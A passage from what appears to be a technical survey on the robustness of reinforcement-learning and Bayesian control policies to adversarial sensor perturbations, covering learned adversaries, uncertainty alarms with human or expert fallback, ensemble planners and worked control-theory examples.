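Once the policy is fixed, the adversary's task is an ordinary decision process. The adversary observes the true state, chooses a false reading to give the controller, and receives the controller's reward with the sign reversed. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) therefore used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a neural network as the adversary. The training uses only the results of running the controller many times, so it needs no access to the policy's gradients.

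They tested it on policies for four simulated robots, using between 11 and 111 readings of each robot's position and motion. The table gives the average reward over 50 runs, with ε measured on the normalised readings.

| Robot | ε | No attack | Random noise | Largest action change | Estimated reward | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3167 | 2101 | 1410 | 794 | 636 |
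| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4472 | 3007 | 2869 | 1336 | 1086 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5687 | 5261 | 1759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7117 | 5486 | 1836 | 489 | −660 |

The "largest action change" attack picks the false reading that alters the current action most. The "estimated reward" attack follows the gradient of a separately trained estimate of future reward, and that estimate assumes that the attack stops after the current step. The learned adversary takes its own later perturbations into account. With the estimated-reward attack the Ant and HalfCheetah robots more or less stopped moving, while the learned adversary made them run backwards, which is why their rewards are negative. (Zhang and colleagues report the lowest reward over several settings for the two strongest attacks, which favours them slightly.)

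Weaker attacks can make policies look much more robust than they are. An older method uses the estimate of future reward from the policy's training. It did less damage than random noise on two of the four robots, so an experimenter who relied on it would have judged those policies fairly robust. If that estimate is poor, its gradient is a poor guide to which perturbations do harm, much as masked gradients defeat attacks on classifiers.

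A policy can be vulnerable to perturbed inputs even without a neural network's approximation errors. Zhang and colleagues show this in a small grid world, where an agent must reach a target and avoid traps while an adversary can report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one. The policy is a table of the best action for every cell, so it has no approximation error, yet the agent repeatedly runs into a trap under the optimal adversary. Averaging cannot help here, because every network in a well-trained ensemble would choose the same action for the reported cell. An uncertainty alarm would not trigger either, because the reported cell is familiar to the agent.

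A policy with memory can do better because it can compare the current reading with earlier ones. In the grid world, a controller with eight memory states almost eliminated the adversary's effect. Memory alone was not enough on the robots, where a recurrent network (which carries information from step to step) trained without an adversary still scored −513 on Ant and −886 on HalfCheetah under the strongest attack.

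Step-by-step attacks can be enough when the input is an image and the policy chooses among a few actions. In the 2020 experiments on Atari games, Zhang and colleagues changed each pixel by at most one grey level. Ten steps of PGD on each frame lowered an ordinary policy's score from 21 to −21 in Pong, the highest and lowest possible scores, and from 34 to 0 in Freeway.

For small systems, an exact search can show how close a learned adversary comes to the worst case. The search builds a tree of trajectories and, at each step, uses a verification program to find the smallest error in the reading that would change the network's action. It always extends the trajectory that needs the least noise, so no attack weaker than the one it finds can cause a failure from the same starting state within the number of steps searched.

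In a task where a cart has to keep a pole upright, this search found a failure with noise of 1.6% of each reading's range. The learned adversary first succeeded at 1.65% but needed 2.5% to succeed every time. Two attacks that perturb the readings only at chosen critical moments first succeeded at 13.2% and 14.7%. A test using only those two attacks would have made the controller seem about eight times as robust as it was.

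The same search found that noise of about 0.63% of each reading's range can lead an aircraft into a mid-air collision while it follows the advice of a collision-avoidance network. For a network that flies one aircraft in formation with another, the search needed noise of 7.1% to make it fail. Every failure came from noise at multiple steps, and most of the trajectories for the two aircraft systems needed noise at more than three quarters of their steps.

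### How much error can a policy tolerate?

Using the same ε for every reading hides large differences in how much an error in each one affects the reward. In *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) took a Hopper policy that earned 3548 without noise and added a constant error to one reading at a time. The policy still earned 3584 with an error of 0.4 in the torso's angle, but only 415 with the same error in the torso's speed of rotation. The ranking of the readings also depends on the size of the error. At 0.2, an error in the robot's height did the most damage, cutting the reward to 2169, while an error in the speed of rotation still left it at 3396.

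Chen and colleagues therefore fix the loss that a designer will accept and look for the largest errors that stay within it. Let $r_i(s)$ be the permitted error in reading $i$ when the robot is in state $s$, and let $J$ be the expected discounted reward. They want to solve

$$\max_r \; \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_i r_i(s)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_\nu \,\big[J(\pi) - J(\pi_\nu)\big] \le \beta$$

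where $\pi_\nu$ is the policy under attack by adversary $\nu$ and $\beta$ is the acceptable loss. The permitted errors can vary with the state, so a robot that is about to fall can have smaller ones than a robot that stands firmly.

This problem is generally intractable because an attacked robot visits different states from an undisturbed one, and which states it visits depends on the attack. Chen and colleagues approximate it using only the states that the undisturbed policy visits, and subtract a penalty of strength $\alpha$ for attacks that change the action probabilities a lot. After further approximations, the solution is

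$$r^*(s) = M(s)^{-1}\big(\kappa \mathbf{1} - |g(s)|\big)$$

Here $g(s)$ measures how fast the quality of the action changes with each reading, $M(s)$ is a diagonal matrix that bounds how fast that rate changes, and $\kappa$ is a single number that grows with $\beta$. A reading gets a small allowance if either measure of sensitivity is high.

The result is an estimate rather than a guarantee, because their bound allows the loss to exceed $\beta$ by up to $\gamma^2 A_{\max}^2 / \big(2\alpha(1-\gamma)^3\big)$, where $A_{\max}$ is the most that a single action can gain or lose compared with the policy's average. With a typical $\gamma$ of 0.99 and the $\alpha$ of 0.15 they use for PPO on Hopper, the allowed excess is more than three million times $A_{\max}^2$. The actual losses in their experiments stayed closer to the target, and they describe the control as moderate.

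The method would suit a comparison between a Bayesian and an ordinary policy, because it could measure which tolerates larger errors for the same loss of reward, without anyone choosing in advance an ε that might favour one of them. But the policies that Chen and colleagues list are ordinary networks trained with PPO and its more robust variants.

### Bayesian steering in unfamiliar scenes

Michelmore and colleagues give the most careful measurements of a Bayesian steering policy. In one experiment, the simulated car starts 40 metres from a parked vehicle. In unfamiliar conditions, the controller trained by VI had an estimated safety of 0.00, meaning it almost always crashed. When the alarm described earlier could slow or stop the car, the estimate rose to 0.90. In conditions like those in the training data, the car with the alarm scored 1.00 and never signalled the operator to take over.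 Each estimate has a margin of error of 0.05.

Both versions of the network predicted steering from a distribution over weights, so the whole improvement came from the fallback. The rise in uncertainty was useful, but Michelmore and colleagues set the alarm's thresholds using the spike they had seen when the car approached the obstacle without an alarm. Their result shows that the alarm works for a hazard like the one they had studied, but an attacker would try to prevent that spike.

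Their other experiment compares the three inference methods without a fallback. The car has to enter a roundabout and take the first exit in various kinds of weather. The estimated probability of staying within the safety boundaries was 0.91 for VI, 0.77 for HMC and 0.58 for Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout was the only method with a perfect score in the training weather, and it scored 0.87 when rain was left out. Since 0.58 is two thirds of 0.87, the scores are consistent with a third of the test drives being in rain and the dropout controller failing all of them.

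HMC, the method closest to the exact posterior, did worse than VI here. Michelmore and colleagues attribute this to its wide variance, which took more of the car's paths outside the boundaries. In the classifier experiments, HMC's extra uncertainty had made it the best detector of attacks. Wide variance can therefore help with detecting attacks but worsen driving when the controller uses the same distribution to choose the steering angle.

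The experiments did not include an ordinary network with the same architecture and training data, so the roundabout results can be used to rank three approximations to a posterior, but not to tell whether having a posterior made the car safer. The changes in weather and location were large and natural, so neither experiment tested robustness to small perturbations.

A later experiment used LIDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, instead of a camera. In *Automatic AI controller that can drive with confidence*, Kumari, Kumar and colleagues (2024) trained a BNN to steer in the racing simulator TORCS, and they describe VI as the method for fitting it. The training data came from a conventional controller on a single track. The BNN then completed a lap of a different track, just over 7 kilometres long, at a target speed of 60 miles an hour without leaving the road.

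On harder tracks with hairpin bends, a person took over whenever the network's uncertainty stayed high. The measure of uncertainty was the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the predicted steering divided by its mean, as a percentage. Control passed to the person when this value stayed beyond ±3% for 50 simulation steps of 2 milliseconds each, and returned to the network after 50 steps within those limits. The person took over at a single hairpin on one of these tracks and at several on another.

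The coefficient of variation is a poor alarm for steering because it divides by the mean. A standard deviation of 0.01 gives a coefficient of 2 when the steering command is 0.5, and 20 when the command is 0.05. The same uncertainty therefore produces a coefficient ten times larger on a nearly straight road than in a bend. The delay matters less, because the car travels only 2.7 metres in 50 steps. But an attacker could keep restarting the count by causing a single confident reading every tenth of a second.

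Kumari and colleagues say that their controller generalises better than others when training data is scarce, but they report no other controller's results and leave the comparison to future work. They tested the controller only on new tracks, with no noise, faults or attacks. It completed a lap, but this does not show that modelling uncertainty helped, because an ordinary network might have completed it too. On the harder tracks, a person drove the car when the network was least certain.

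### Choosing when to hand over

The experiments described so far used hand-chosen thresholds. Lee, Saigol and Theodorou (2018), in *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control*, also learn the threshold. Their dropout network imitates an expert planner that knows the system's full state. At each step they add the epistemic and aleatoric variances of the network's output, and the expert takes over if the total exceeds the threshold.

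If the threshold were trained only for success, it would fall to zero, because the expert always does better than the network that imitates it. Lee and colleagues therefore give one point for each step that the network controls and a bonus, equal to the maximum number of steps, if the run succeeds. With a maximum of 200 steps, a successful run earns 200 points if the network hands over immediately and 250 if it hands over at step 50, while a run that crashes at step 100 with the network still in control earns 100. To find a good threshold, they draw candidates from a Gaussian distribution, keep those that score best, fit a new Gaussian to them and repeat.

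This reward favours the latest handover that still succeeds, so the learned threshold leaves little margin for the kind of disturbance used in training. A disturbance that develops slightly faster could leave the expert too little time. To add margin, a designer would have to reward earlier handovers or train on worse disturbances than the car is likely to encounter.

Lee and colleagues tested three disturbances. In the first task, a network that knew the full state of a cart and pole had to hand over to an expert after the cart's mass dropped suddenly from 1.0 to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, which is a change in the system rather than a false reading. In the second, the network saw the cart and pole through a camera, and the image included an object that had not appeared in training. In the third, a simulated car driving at 5 metres a second had to avoid an unfamiliar kind of obstacle. In each task,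 they found a handover threshold at which the expert could usually recover.

The uncertainty also responded unevenly in the camera experiments. It grew with the size of the added object, and with colour images it was so sensitive to the object's colour that Lee and colleagues switched to greyscale. An uncertainty estimate that responds mainly to large or oddly coloured objects may miss a faint pattern spread over the whole image. Even with the unfamiliar obstacle in plain view, the uncertainty rose far later than the researchers would have liked, and at 5 metres a second, each half-second of delay means another 2.5 metres travelled.

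The safety gain in this study comes from the expert, which receives the true state and is therefore unaffected by false camera images. A car whose fallback relies on the same camera as the network would not have this protection, because the attack that caused the alarm could also corrupt the fallback.

### Switching between sensors

The clearest evidence that a Bayesian policy can keep working when sensor readings are bad comes from a real one-fifth-scale car. In *Ensemble Bayesian Decision Making with Redundant Deep Perceptual Control Policies*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2018) gave the car three dropout networks. One received position and motion data from a GPS module, and each of the other two received images from its own camera. Each network had learned to imitate an expert over 100 laps of an oval track. At every step, the car ran each network ten times, computed the variance of its steering,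 and used the steering from the network with the lowest variance.

They then corrupted the inputs with false GPS positions that placed the car outside the track and grey bars that covered rows of the camera images. When each network drove alone, the car crashed soon after the noise began in all ten runs. With all three networks available, the car completed 51 laps over three runs without a failure, including laps with noise in the GPS, in the left camera and in both cameras. At least one sensor was always free of injected noise.

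Each network that crashed on its own was already Bayesian and steered by the average of ten dropout samples. Averaging within a network therefore gave no protection against these faults. The car survived because it had another source of information and a signal that told it when to switch. That signal was much clearer for GPS faults than for image faults:

| Injected noise | GPS network used | Left camera used | Right camera used |
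|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 13.9% | 12.7% |
| GPS | 22.7% | 42.7% | 34.6% |
| Left camera | 72.5% | 10.0% | 17.5% |
| Both cameras | 83.6% | 8.1% | 8.3% |

False GPS positions raised the GPS network's variance by orders of magnitude, while the grey bars only doubled the variance of a camera network. The car still sometimes used the corrupted sensor. Lee and colleagues explain that the noise was frequent but not continuous, so the sensor was often usable.

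They followed one network because averaging a left turn and a right turn can send the car straight into an obstacle. But they did not compare their rule with one that ignores uncertainty, such as taking the middle one of the three steering commands. If one sensor fails and the other two networks roughly agree, the middle command stays at or between their two commands, however wrong the third is. That rule could fail when both cameras are faulty, and a measure of uncertainty should be most useful in that case.

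Because the car follows the network with the lowest variance, an attacker could also gain full control of the steering by making one network confidently wrong. Under simple averaging, that network would contribute only a third of the command. Such an attack is plausible, because the dropout classifiers that Feng and colleagues attacked were often more certain about attacked images than about clean ones.

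Some false readings could mislead the network without being carefully optimised. If a GPS error moves the reported position a little further along the track, the network receives a position that appeared 100 times in training, so its uncertainty will probably be low. In the experiment, the false positions lay outside the track, where the network had no training data. The result is therefore good evidence about gross sensor failure but weak evidence about subtle errors.

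### What a strong attack on a Bayesian policy would involve

None of the four studies of Bayesian steering used a perturbation chosen to do the most harm, either in a single frame or over a whole drive. Zhang and colleagues attacked policies with a learned adversary, but those policies were not Bayesian. These experiments therefore don't show how a Bayesian policy would perform against a strong attacker in closed loop.

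The learned adversary is well suited to testing this. It doesn't use the policy's gradients, so the numerical errors and vanishing gradients that made some Bayesian classifiers look robust could not mask a weakness. It can also attack a controller that draws new weights at every step, because it learns from the average result of many drives. It can be trained against the whole system, including the averaging, the alarm and the fallback. If the alarm depends on the last 50 readings, the adversary needs the current count as an input to time its perturbations well.

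The adversary's reward would have to distinguish between lowering the driving score and causing undetected accidents, because a controller could do well on one test and badly on the other. An adversary rewarded only for lowering the score may learn to make the car stop, since a stationary car makes no progress. To look for undetected accidents, the experimenter would reward the adversary for a collision only if no alarm had sounded in time for the fallback to prevent it.

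Attacks that need many false readings give an alarm more chances to detect them. If the alarm caught each attacked frame independently with a probability of 10%, it would sound at least once in 20 frames with a probability of 88%. But successive frames look alike, so a perturbation that keeps the networks in agreement on one frame will probably do so on the next. How much a long attack helps the defender therefore has to be measured, because it can't be calculated from results on single images.

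A fair comparison also needs an ordinary policy with the same fallback. A single network can trigger the fallback, for example when its estimate of the noise in its output is high. If that version survives as many attacks as the Bayesian one, the protection comes from the fallback, not the posterior. Results should cover many training runs, because policies trained in the same way can differ widely in robustness. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 policies for each method, attacked all of them and reported the one with median robustness.

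This attack would be harder to carry out on a controller that steers from camera images. The adversaries in Zhang and colleagues' experiments had to choose at most 111 numbers per step, while even the small images used by Michelmore and colleagues have 3,072 pixels. A learned adversary could instead choose only the wrong steering angle that would do the most damage later in the drive. PGD could then search for a change to the current image that moves the averaged prediction to that angle without raising the networks' disagreement.

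## Does it help a controller to be uncertain about the system or its sensors?

A planner can leave a safety margin when its predictions are uncertain, but the experiments on policies did not test this. The margin covers only the errors the designer has modelled. Uncertainty about how the system moves can make a controller either less or more sensitive to false sensor readings.

### Averaging over dynamics models or planning for the worst one

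Planners often represent uncertainty with a probabilistic ensemble of networks. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design, in which each network trains on its own random resample of the recorded data and predicts the next state as a Gaussian distribution. The widths of the Gaussians represent aleatoric uncertainty, and the networks' disagreement represents epistemic uncertainty. To score a plan, the planner simulates it many times and averages the rewards. At every simulated step, it picks one network at random and draws the next state from that network's Gaussian.

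Picking a new network at every step can understate the effect of a lasting error. Suppose half of the networks predict that a car drifts 0.1 metres to the left per step, and half predict the same drift to the right. If either half is correct, the car is 2.5 metres off course after 25 steps. In the simulations, the drifts partly cancel, so the typical offset is only $0.1 \times \sqrt{25} = 0.5$ metres. Keeping the same network for a whole simulation would give 2.5 metres.

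Averaging over the networks can also lead to a different action from planning for the worst of them. Take a system with a single state $x$, its distance from a target, which changes by

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the control. If $a$ is above 1, the distance grows unless the controller acts. With $u_t = -k x_t$, the next state is $(a-k)x_t$, so the best gain $k$ depends on $a$. Suppose four networks estimate $a$ as 1.1 and a fifth estimates it as 2.1. Minimising the average squared next state gives $k = 1.3$, the mean of the five estimates. Minimising the largest next state that any network predicts gives $k = 1.6$, halfway between the extremes.

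If the fifth network is right, the averaging planner removes only 20% of the deviation at each step, while the worst-case planner removes half. If the other four are right, the averaging planner overshoots by 20% and the worst-case planner by 50%. Distributionally robust control is a compromise between the two planners that plans for the worst probability distribution close to the estimated one. *Distributionally Robust Control via Stein Variational Inference for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Sathyanarayan, Vantilborgh and colleagues, 2026) applies it to robots that handle objects, where contact makes the motion hard to predict.

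### How uncertainty about the system changes the effect of false readings

Now suppose that the sensor reports $x_t + d_t$ instead of $x_t$, with an error $d_t$ of at most $D$ in either direction. The controller applies $u_t = -k(x_t + d_t)$, so

$$x_{t+1} = (a-k)\,x_t - k\,d_t$$

Each error moves the state by up to $kD$, and the effect of earlier errors shrinks by a factor of $|a-k|$ at every step. If this factor is below 1, the worst deviation that an attacker can sustain is

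$$\frac{kD}{1-|a-k|}$$

Suppose the true value of $a$ is 1.2. A designer who knows this might choose the gain that stabilises the system with the least total squared control effort, which is $a - 1/a = 0.367$. A designer who knows only a range for $a$ might set the gain to the midpoint of that range, which makes the worst-case recovery as fast as possible.

| What the designer knows | Gain | Worst lasting deviation | Most harmful error |
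|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 1.2$ | 0.367 | 2.2D | Constant |
| $a$ is between 1.0 and 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2D | Any error of size $D$ |
| $a$ is between 1.2 and 2.2 | 1.7 | 3.4D | Changes sign at every step |

Moderate uncertainty about $a$ nearly halves the sensitivity to false readings, while greater uncertainty increases it by more than half. In both cases the designer has prepared for an unknown $a$, and the change in sensitivity is a side effect.

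For an unstable system, the direction of the side effect depends on whether the gain is above or below $a$. Raising the gain towards $a$ speeds up recovery by more than it amplifies the sensor error. Beyond $a$, the controller overshoots, and an attacker can time the errors to add to the overshoot. No constant gain can guarantee a deviation below $1.2D$ here, so the designer in the second row happens to have chosen the best one. By contrast, when the system is stable without control, as with $a = 0.8$, a gain of zero ignores the sensor and false readings have no effect, while a gain of 0.8 allows a deviation of $0.8D$.

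If most of the ensemble's five networks are right, planning for the worst one doubles the deviation caused by false readings, from $1.6D$ to $3.2D$. If the fifth network is right, the same plan halves the deviation, from $6.5D$ to $3.2D$. No single gain stabilises the system for all plausible values of $a$ if they span a range of 2 or more, so a designer then has to learn more about the system before relying on a margin.

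### Uncertainty about the sensors

A designer who distrusts a sensor can have the controller act on an estimate that combines the latest reading with a prediction. The standard method is the Kalman filter. If the prediction has variance $P$ and the sensor noise has variance $R$, the filter moves the estimate from the prediction towards the reading by a fraction

$$K = \frac{P}{P+R}$$

With $P = 1$, a single false reading moves the estimate by 0.91 of the reading's error when $R = 0.1$ and by half of it when $R = 1$.

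A constant sensor error eventually enters the estimate in full. Suppose the state follows a random walk, so the best prediction is the previous estimate, and every reading is too high by $d$. After $n$ readings, the estimate is too high by $d\,(1-(1-K)^n)$. With $K = 0.5$, the error reaches 97% of $d$ after five readings, and with $K = 0.91$ it reaches 99% after two. Treating the sensor as less reliable delays the error by a few steps but does not reduce its final size.

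The filter can also compare each reading with its prediction and raise an alarm if they differ too much. With $P = R = 1$, the difference has a standard deviation of 1.4 without an attack, so an offset of 1 is within the normal range. The difference then shrinks as the estimate adapts to the offset.

For an unstable system, the filter can worsen the effect of a lasting false reading. With $a = 1.2$, the gain of 0.367 and a filter with $K = 0.5$, the filter's prediction multiplies any error in the previous estimate by 1.2, so the estimate ends up wrong by $0.5d/(1 - 0.5 \times 1.2) = 1.25d$. The worst lasting deviation therefore rises from $2.2D$ to $2.75D$. But the filter helps against a single false reading, which moves the state by at most $0.29D$ instead of $0.37D$.

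### Bayesian control design

In *Robustness of Control Design via Bayesian Learning*, Ashenafi, Sirichotiyakul and Satici (2022) aim to give controllers the robustness reported for Bayesian learning. As motivation, they cite 2019 studies of Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks by Cardelli, Laurenti and others, which they interpret as showing that Bayesian models withstand input and parameter perturbations better than models with a single set of parameter values.

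Their own analysis contains no neural network. The state changes at a rate of $px + u$, where $p$ is an uncertain constant, and the control is $u = \theta x$. The cost adds up $\tfrac{1}{2}qx^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}ru^2$ over time, where $q$ and $r$ set the relative importance of accuracy and effort. If $p$ is known and the time is unlimited, the best gain is

$$\theta^* = -p - \sqrt{p^2 + q/r}$$

Ashenafi and colleagues give $p$ a Gaussian distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 5, and set $q = 100$ and $r = 1$. Using only the mean of $p$ gives a gain of −16.180. Averaging the best gain over all possible values of $p$ gives −17.046. The system is stable if $p$ is smaller than the size of the gain, so averaging lowers the probability of instability from 1.3% to 0.8%.

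This modest margin does not come from learning. The distribution over gains, which the paper calls a posterior, is the initial belief about $p$ passed through the formula, without any measurements. The average gain does not minimise the expected cost either. With any fixed gain, there is some chance that $p$ is too large for stability, so the expected cost over unlimited time is infinite. The reported expected cost of 8.523 is for a controller that uses the right gain for each value of $p$.

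They then add Gaussian measurement noise, limit the time to 3, and set $q = r = 1$ and the mean of $p$ to 3. The best gain grows with uncertainty about $p$ and shrinks with measurement noise. A designer who ignores both picks a gain of −6.162 and expects a cost of 3.081. With a noise level of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.6 for $p$, Ashenafi and colleagues report a true expected cost of 14.907, but their printed formula gives only about 6.6. The designer underestimates the cost by a factor of about five if the reported figure is right, or about two if the formula is right.

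Preparing a controller for random noise can make it more vulnerable to a constant sensor error. If $p$ is known to be 3, their formula has its minimum at a gain of about −4.7, where the cost is 15% lower than at −6.162. A constant sensor error $D$ displaces the state by $|\theta| D/(|\theta| - p)$, which is $1.9D$ at a gain of −6.162 and $2.8D$ at −4.7. The gain of −4.7 suits random errors, which largely cancel over time, but not a constant one.

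The same group went on to use neural networks. In *Robust Data-Driven Passivity-Based Control of Underactuated Systems via Neural Approximators*, Sirichotiyakul, Ashenafi and Satici (2022) demonstrated a Bayesian controller on a simple pendulum. In *Robust Passivity-Based Control of Underactuated Systems via Neural Approximators and Bayesian Inference* (2022), they fitted the posterior over the controller's weights by VI and used the controller to swing up a pendulum driven by a spinning wheel, in simulation and on hardware. *Robust Control of Contact-Rich Robots via Neural Bayesian Inference* (Ashenafi, 2023) extended the approach to robots that make and break contact with their surroundings. The disturbances named in these studies are uncertain physical parameters and measurement errors or noise.

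A distribution over controllers can also come from data. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) starts with a prior over a controller's parameters and updates it to a posterior that gives more weight to controllers with a low cost on recorded noise sequences. The test system was stable and had a single state, and the benchmark was a controller tuned on 1,024 sequences. With only 8 sequences, controllers drawn from the posterior tended to be closer to the benchmark than the controller with the lowest cost on those 8. With 512 sequences, the posterior concentrated around the benchmark. This method protects against tuning a controller too closely to a few samples of noise, but the new noise is still random.

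Other designs use a GP model's uncertainty to keep the system stable despite errors in the learned dynamics. *Data-driven Bayesian Control of Port-Hamiltonian Systems* (2023) does this for physical systems described by their energy and tests it in simulation, and *Physics-informed Learning for Passivity-based Tracking Control* (2025) extends the approach to following a desired path. Such guarantees depend on the model's assumptions. *Stochastic processes and feedback-linearisation for online identification and Bayesian adaptive control* (2013) warns that Bayesian guarantees hold relative to beliefs about the system, and uses a simulated pendulum to show how false prior beliefs can undermine performance.

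### Training against a disturbance and an uncertain model

Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a controller against an adversary that disturbs the system. Their method, RH-UCRL, uses an ensemble of five networks. For each part of the state, the ensemble gives a mean prediction $\mu$ and an epistemic standard deviation $\sigma$. The method treats every next state of the form

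$$\mu + \beta\eta\sigma, \qquad -1 \le \eta \le 1$$

as plausible, where $\beta$ sets the width of the range and $\eta$ can differ from state to state. An optimistic estimate of the reward uses the most favourable $\eta$, and a pessimistic estimate uses the least favourable. Each training episode then has three steps:

1. Choose the controller with the highest optimistic reward against its worst adversary.
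2. Choose the adversary that gives this controller the lowest pessimistic reward.
3. Run both on the real system and retrain the ensemble on the new data.

At the end, the method keeps the controller from the episode with the highest pessimistic reward. It uses optimism to encourage exploration, because a controller trained only on pessimistic estimates might avoid unfamiliar manoeuvres and never collect the data that would show they are safe.

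Curi and colleagues prove that, after enough episodes, the controller is nearly as good as the best robust one. Their bound on the number of episodes contains a factor $C^{2H}$, where $H$ is the length of an episode and $C$ is a constant above 1 that depends on how sharply the system and the policies respond to changes. With $C = 2$ and $H = 10$, this factor is about a million.

The proof also assumes that, with high probability, the true next state stays within the plausible range at every point. The experiments used $\beta = 1$, which limits that range to one standard deviation either side of the prediction. A Gaussian error falls within one standard deviation 68% of the time, but 11 independent errors all do so only 1.5% of the time. The ensemble was recalibrated after each episode, but calibration holds only on average, not at every point.

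The experiments used six simulated robots and three kinds of disturbance: forces of up to 10 units in either direction on parts of the robot's body, an adversary's actions mixed with the controller's at a proportion of 0.3, and changes in mass. For most robots, the mass ranged from 0.001 to 2 times normal. To test robustness to forces and altered actions, Curi and colleagues froze each trained controller and trained a new adversary against it for 200 episodes.

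Under adversarial forces, RH-UCRL had the best worst-case rewards overall and was the only method that kept an inverted pendulum upright. A controller trained with an uncertainty-aware model but no adversary often did well on average but badly in the worst case. Uncertainty-aware modelling therefore gave little protection against these forces unless training also included an adversary.

Another version trained with an adversary but averaged over the ensemble instead of using optimistic and pessimistic estimates. It was also less robust to forces, although it did better when the adversary altered the actions. Curi and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration. If they are right, uncertainty helped mainly by guiding data collection rather than by adding a safety margin when the robot acted. The controller received the true state in all three tests, so none of them measures robustness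 to false sensor readings.

### Adding a margin after training

*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) adds a margin to a controller that has already been trained. At each step, a planner searches for better actions by simulating several steps ahead with an ensemble of dynamics models. After each simulated step, PGD moves the predicted state by up to a fixed radius in the direction that most lowers the expected future reward, and the planner continues from that worse state.

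The planner stops simulating ahead when the predictions of any two networks in the ensemble differ by more than a threshold, and uses the trained controller's estimate of future reward from there. On a simulated robot arm, the method without this stopping rule did worse than the original controller because the planner chose actions whose predicted rewards were wrong, but it did better with the rule. However, the size of the margin comes from the hand-chosen radius, not from the ensemble.

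Herremans and colleagues changed the damping and gear ratio of the robot arm, and the torso mass and friction of a hopping robot. Rewards fell less with the method than without it in every case, including when two properties changed together. Planning without worst-case states often didn't help, though it helped considerably on the arm. For the hopping robot with altered mass, radii from 0.045 to 0.075 worked about equally well, but performance declined at 0.12. The original controllers came from five training runs, each tested over 20 episodes.

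They did not test false readings, but a margin around the predicted next state should cover some of them. If the scalar system's sensor is wrong by $d$, the planner's prediction of the next state is wrong by $ad$. With $a = 1.2$, a radius of 0.06 covers sensor errors of up to 0.05 in the first predicted step. The planner still simulates later steps as if the controller will have an exact reading of each state, so it makes no allowance for a sensor error that persists.

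Frauenknecht and colleagues also stop simulations when the ensemble is too uncertain, but do not use worst-case states. Their method, Infoprop, treats the networks' predictions as noisy measurements of the same quantity and merges them. If two networks predict 1.0 and 1.4, each with a noise variance of 0.01, sampling from them at random gives a total variance of 0.05. Infoprop's merged prediction is 1.2 with a variance of 0.01. Infoprop counts the disagreement towards two limits, one on uncertainty at a single step and one on the total along the path, rather than adding it to the prediction's variance.

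They report that a small one-wheeled robot trained this way raced better than a conventional planner after 11 minutes of real-world data. Separately, a learned safety filter replaced actions that would lead to failure or into uncertain states. It cut failures during training by a factor of about 100 compared with methods that only limit the expected number of failures. Both results concern errors in the dynamics model, not false sensor readings. A false reading may match a familiar state and so cause little disagreement.

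### Guarantees for an uncertain model or an uncertain sensor

A designer can also calculate how likely a policy is to succeed according to an uncertain dynamics model. In *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021) compute a lower bound on the probability that a system reaches a goal without first entering an unsafe state. They divide the states into small regions and work backwards from the goal. For each region, they find sets of network weights that lead from every state in the region to a next region with a known bound. They multiply the posterior probability of these weights by the next region's bound and an allowance for noise, and the product contributes to the current region's bound.

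Wicker and colleagues applied the method to problems with up to 25 state dimensions, including a simulated car, and used it to improve policies as well as to certify them. The certificate covers every path the BNN could predict, but as they note, it is valid only for the BNN they trained. If that BNN is wrong about the real car, the real probability of success can be lower than the bound. The calculation also assumes that the policy acts on the true state. To cover false readings, it would have to allow the policy to choose its action based on any state within $D$ of the true one.

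In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) study sensor errors in systems whose state the controller cannot observe exactly. They describe the sensor by the probability of each observation in each state. For a given policy with limited memory, they look for the largest error $\delta$ in these probabilities for which the expected reward stays above a chosen level. Chen and colleagues asked a similar question about the size of errors in a robot's readings.

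The worst-case reward can only fall as $\delta$ grows, so the method finds $\delta$ by bisection. At each trial value, it calculates the policy's reward with the worst sensor that value allows. Ten halvings of the range from 0 to 1 locate $\delta$ to within 0.001.

Kraske and colleagues treat two cases. In one, the sensor's error probabilities are fixed, as with a badly calibrated camera. In the other, they can depend on everything that has happened so far, which gives an adversary more freedom. In this second case, the worst probabilities can be found separately for each state of the policy's memory, so computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, while the fixed case can take exponential time. They ran the method on problems with tens of thousands of states.

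$\delta$ limits how much a sensor's error probability can change, while $\varepsilon$ limits how far a reading can move. Suppose a camera system detects an obstacle with probability 0.95 when there is one. A tolerance of $\delta = 0.03$ covers wear that lowers this to 0.92. An adversarial perturbation that changes each pixel only slightly might make the system miss the obstacle every time. The detection probability would then fall to zero, and covering that drop would require $\delta = 0.95$. A policy that tolerates realistic sensor wear can therefore still fail under a perturbation too small to see.

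## Does the protection extend to inputs unlike the training data?

The cancellation theorem concerns the slope of the averaged output at points on the data manifold. Rain on the lens, a failed sensor or a kind of road missing from the training data produces inputs off that manifold, so the theorem does not cover them. For such inputs, the output depends mostly on the prior and the network's architecture. With common choices of both, a Bayesian network can do worse than an ordinary one.

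### Slopes away from the data

In the GP proof, the orthogonal slope vanishes because $v \cdot (x - x_i) = 0$ whenever the test image $x$ and the training image $x_i$ both lie in the data subspace. If $x$ lies a distance $t$ off the subspace in the direction $v$, this product equals $t$ and the slope returns. With the Gaussian kernel, it is

$$-\frac{t}{\ell^2}\, e^{-t^2/2\ell^2}\, m_0$$

where $m_0$ is the mean output at the nearest point of the subspace. The slope is steepest one length-scale away, where the output changes at a rate of 61% of $m_0$ per length-scale. An attacker who starts from an image that is already unusual therefore has a gradient to follow.

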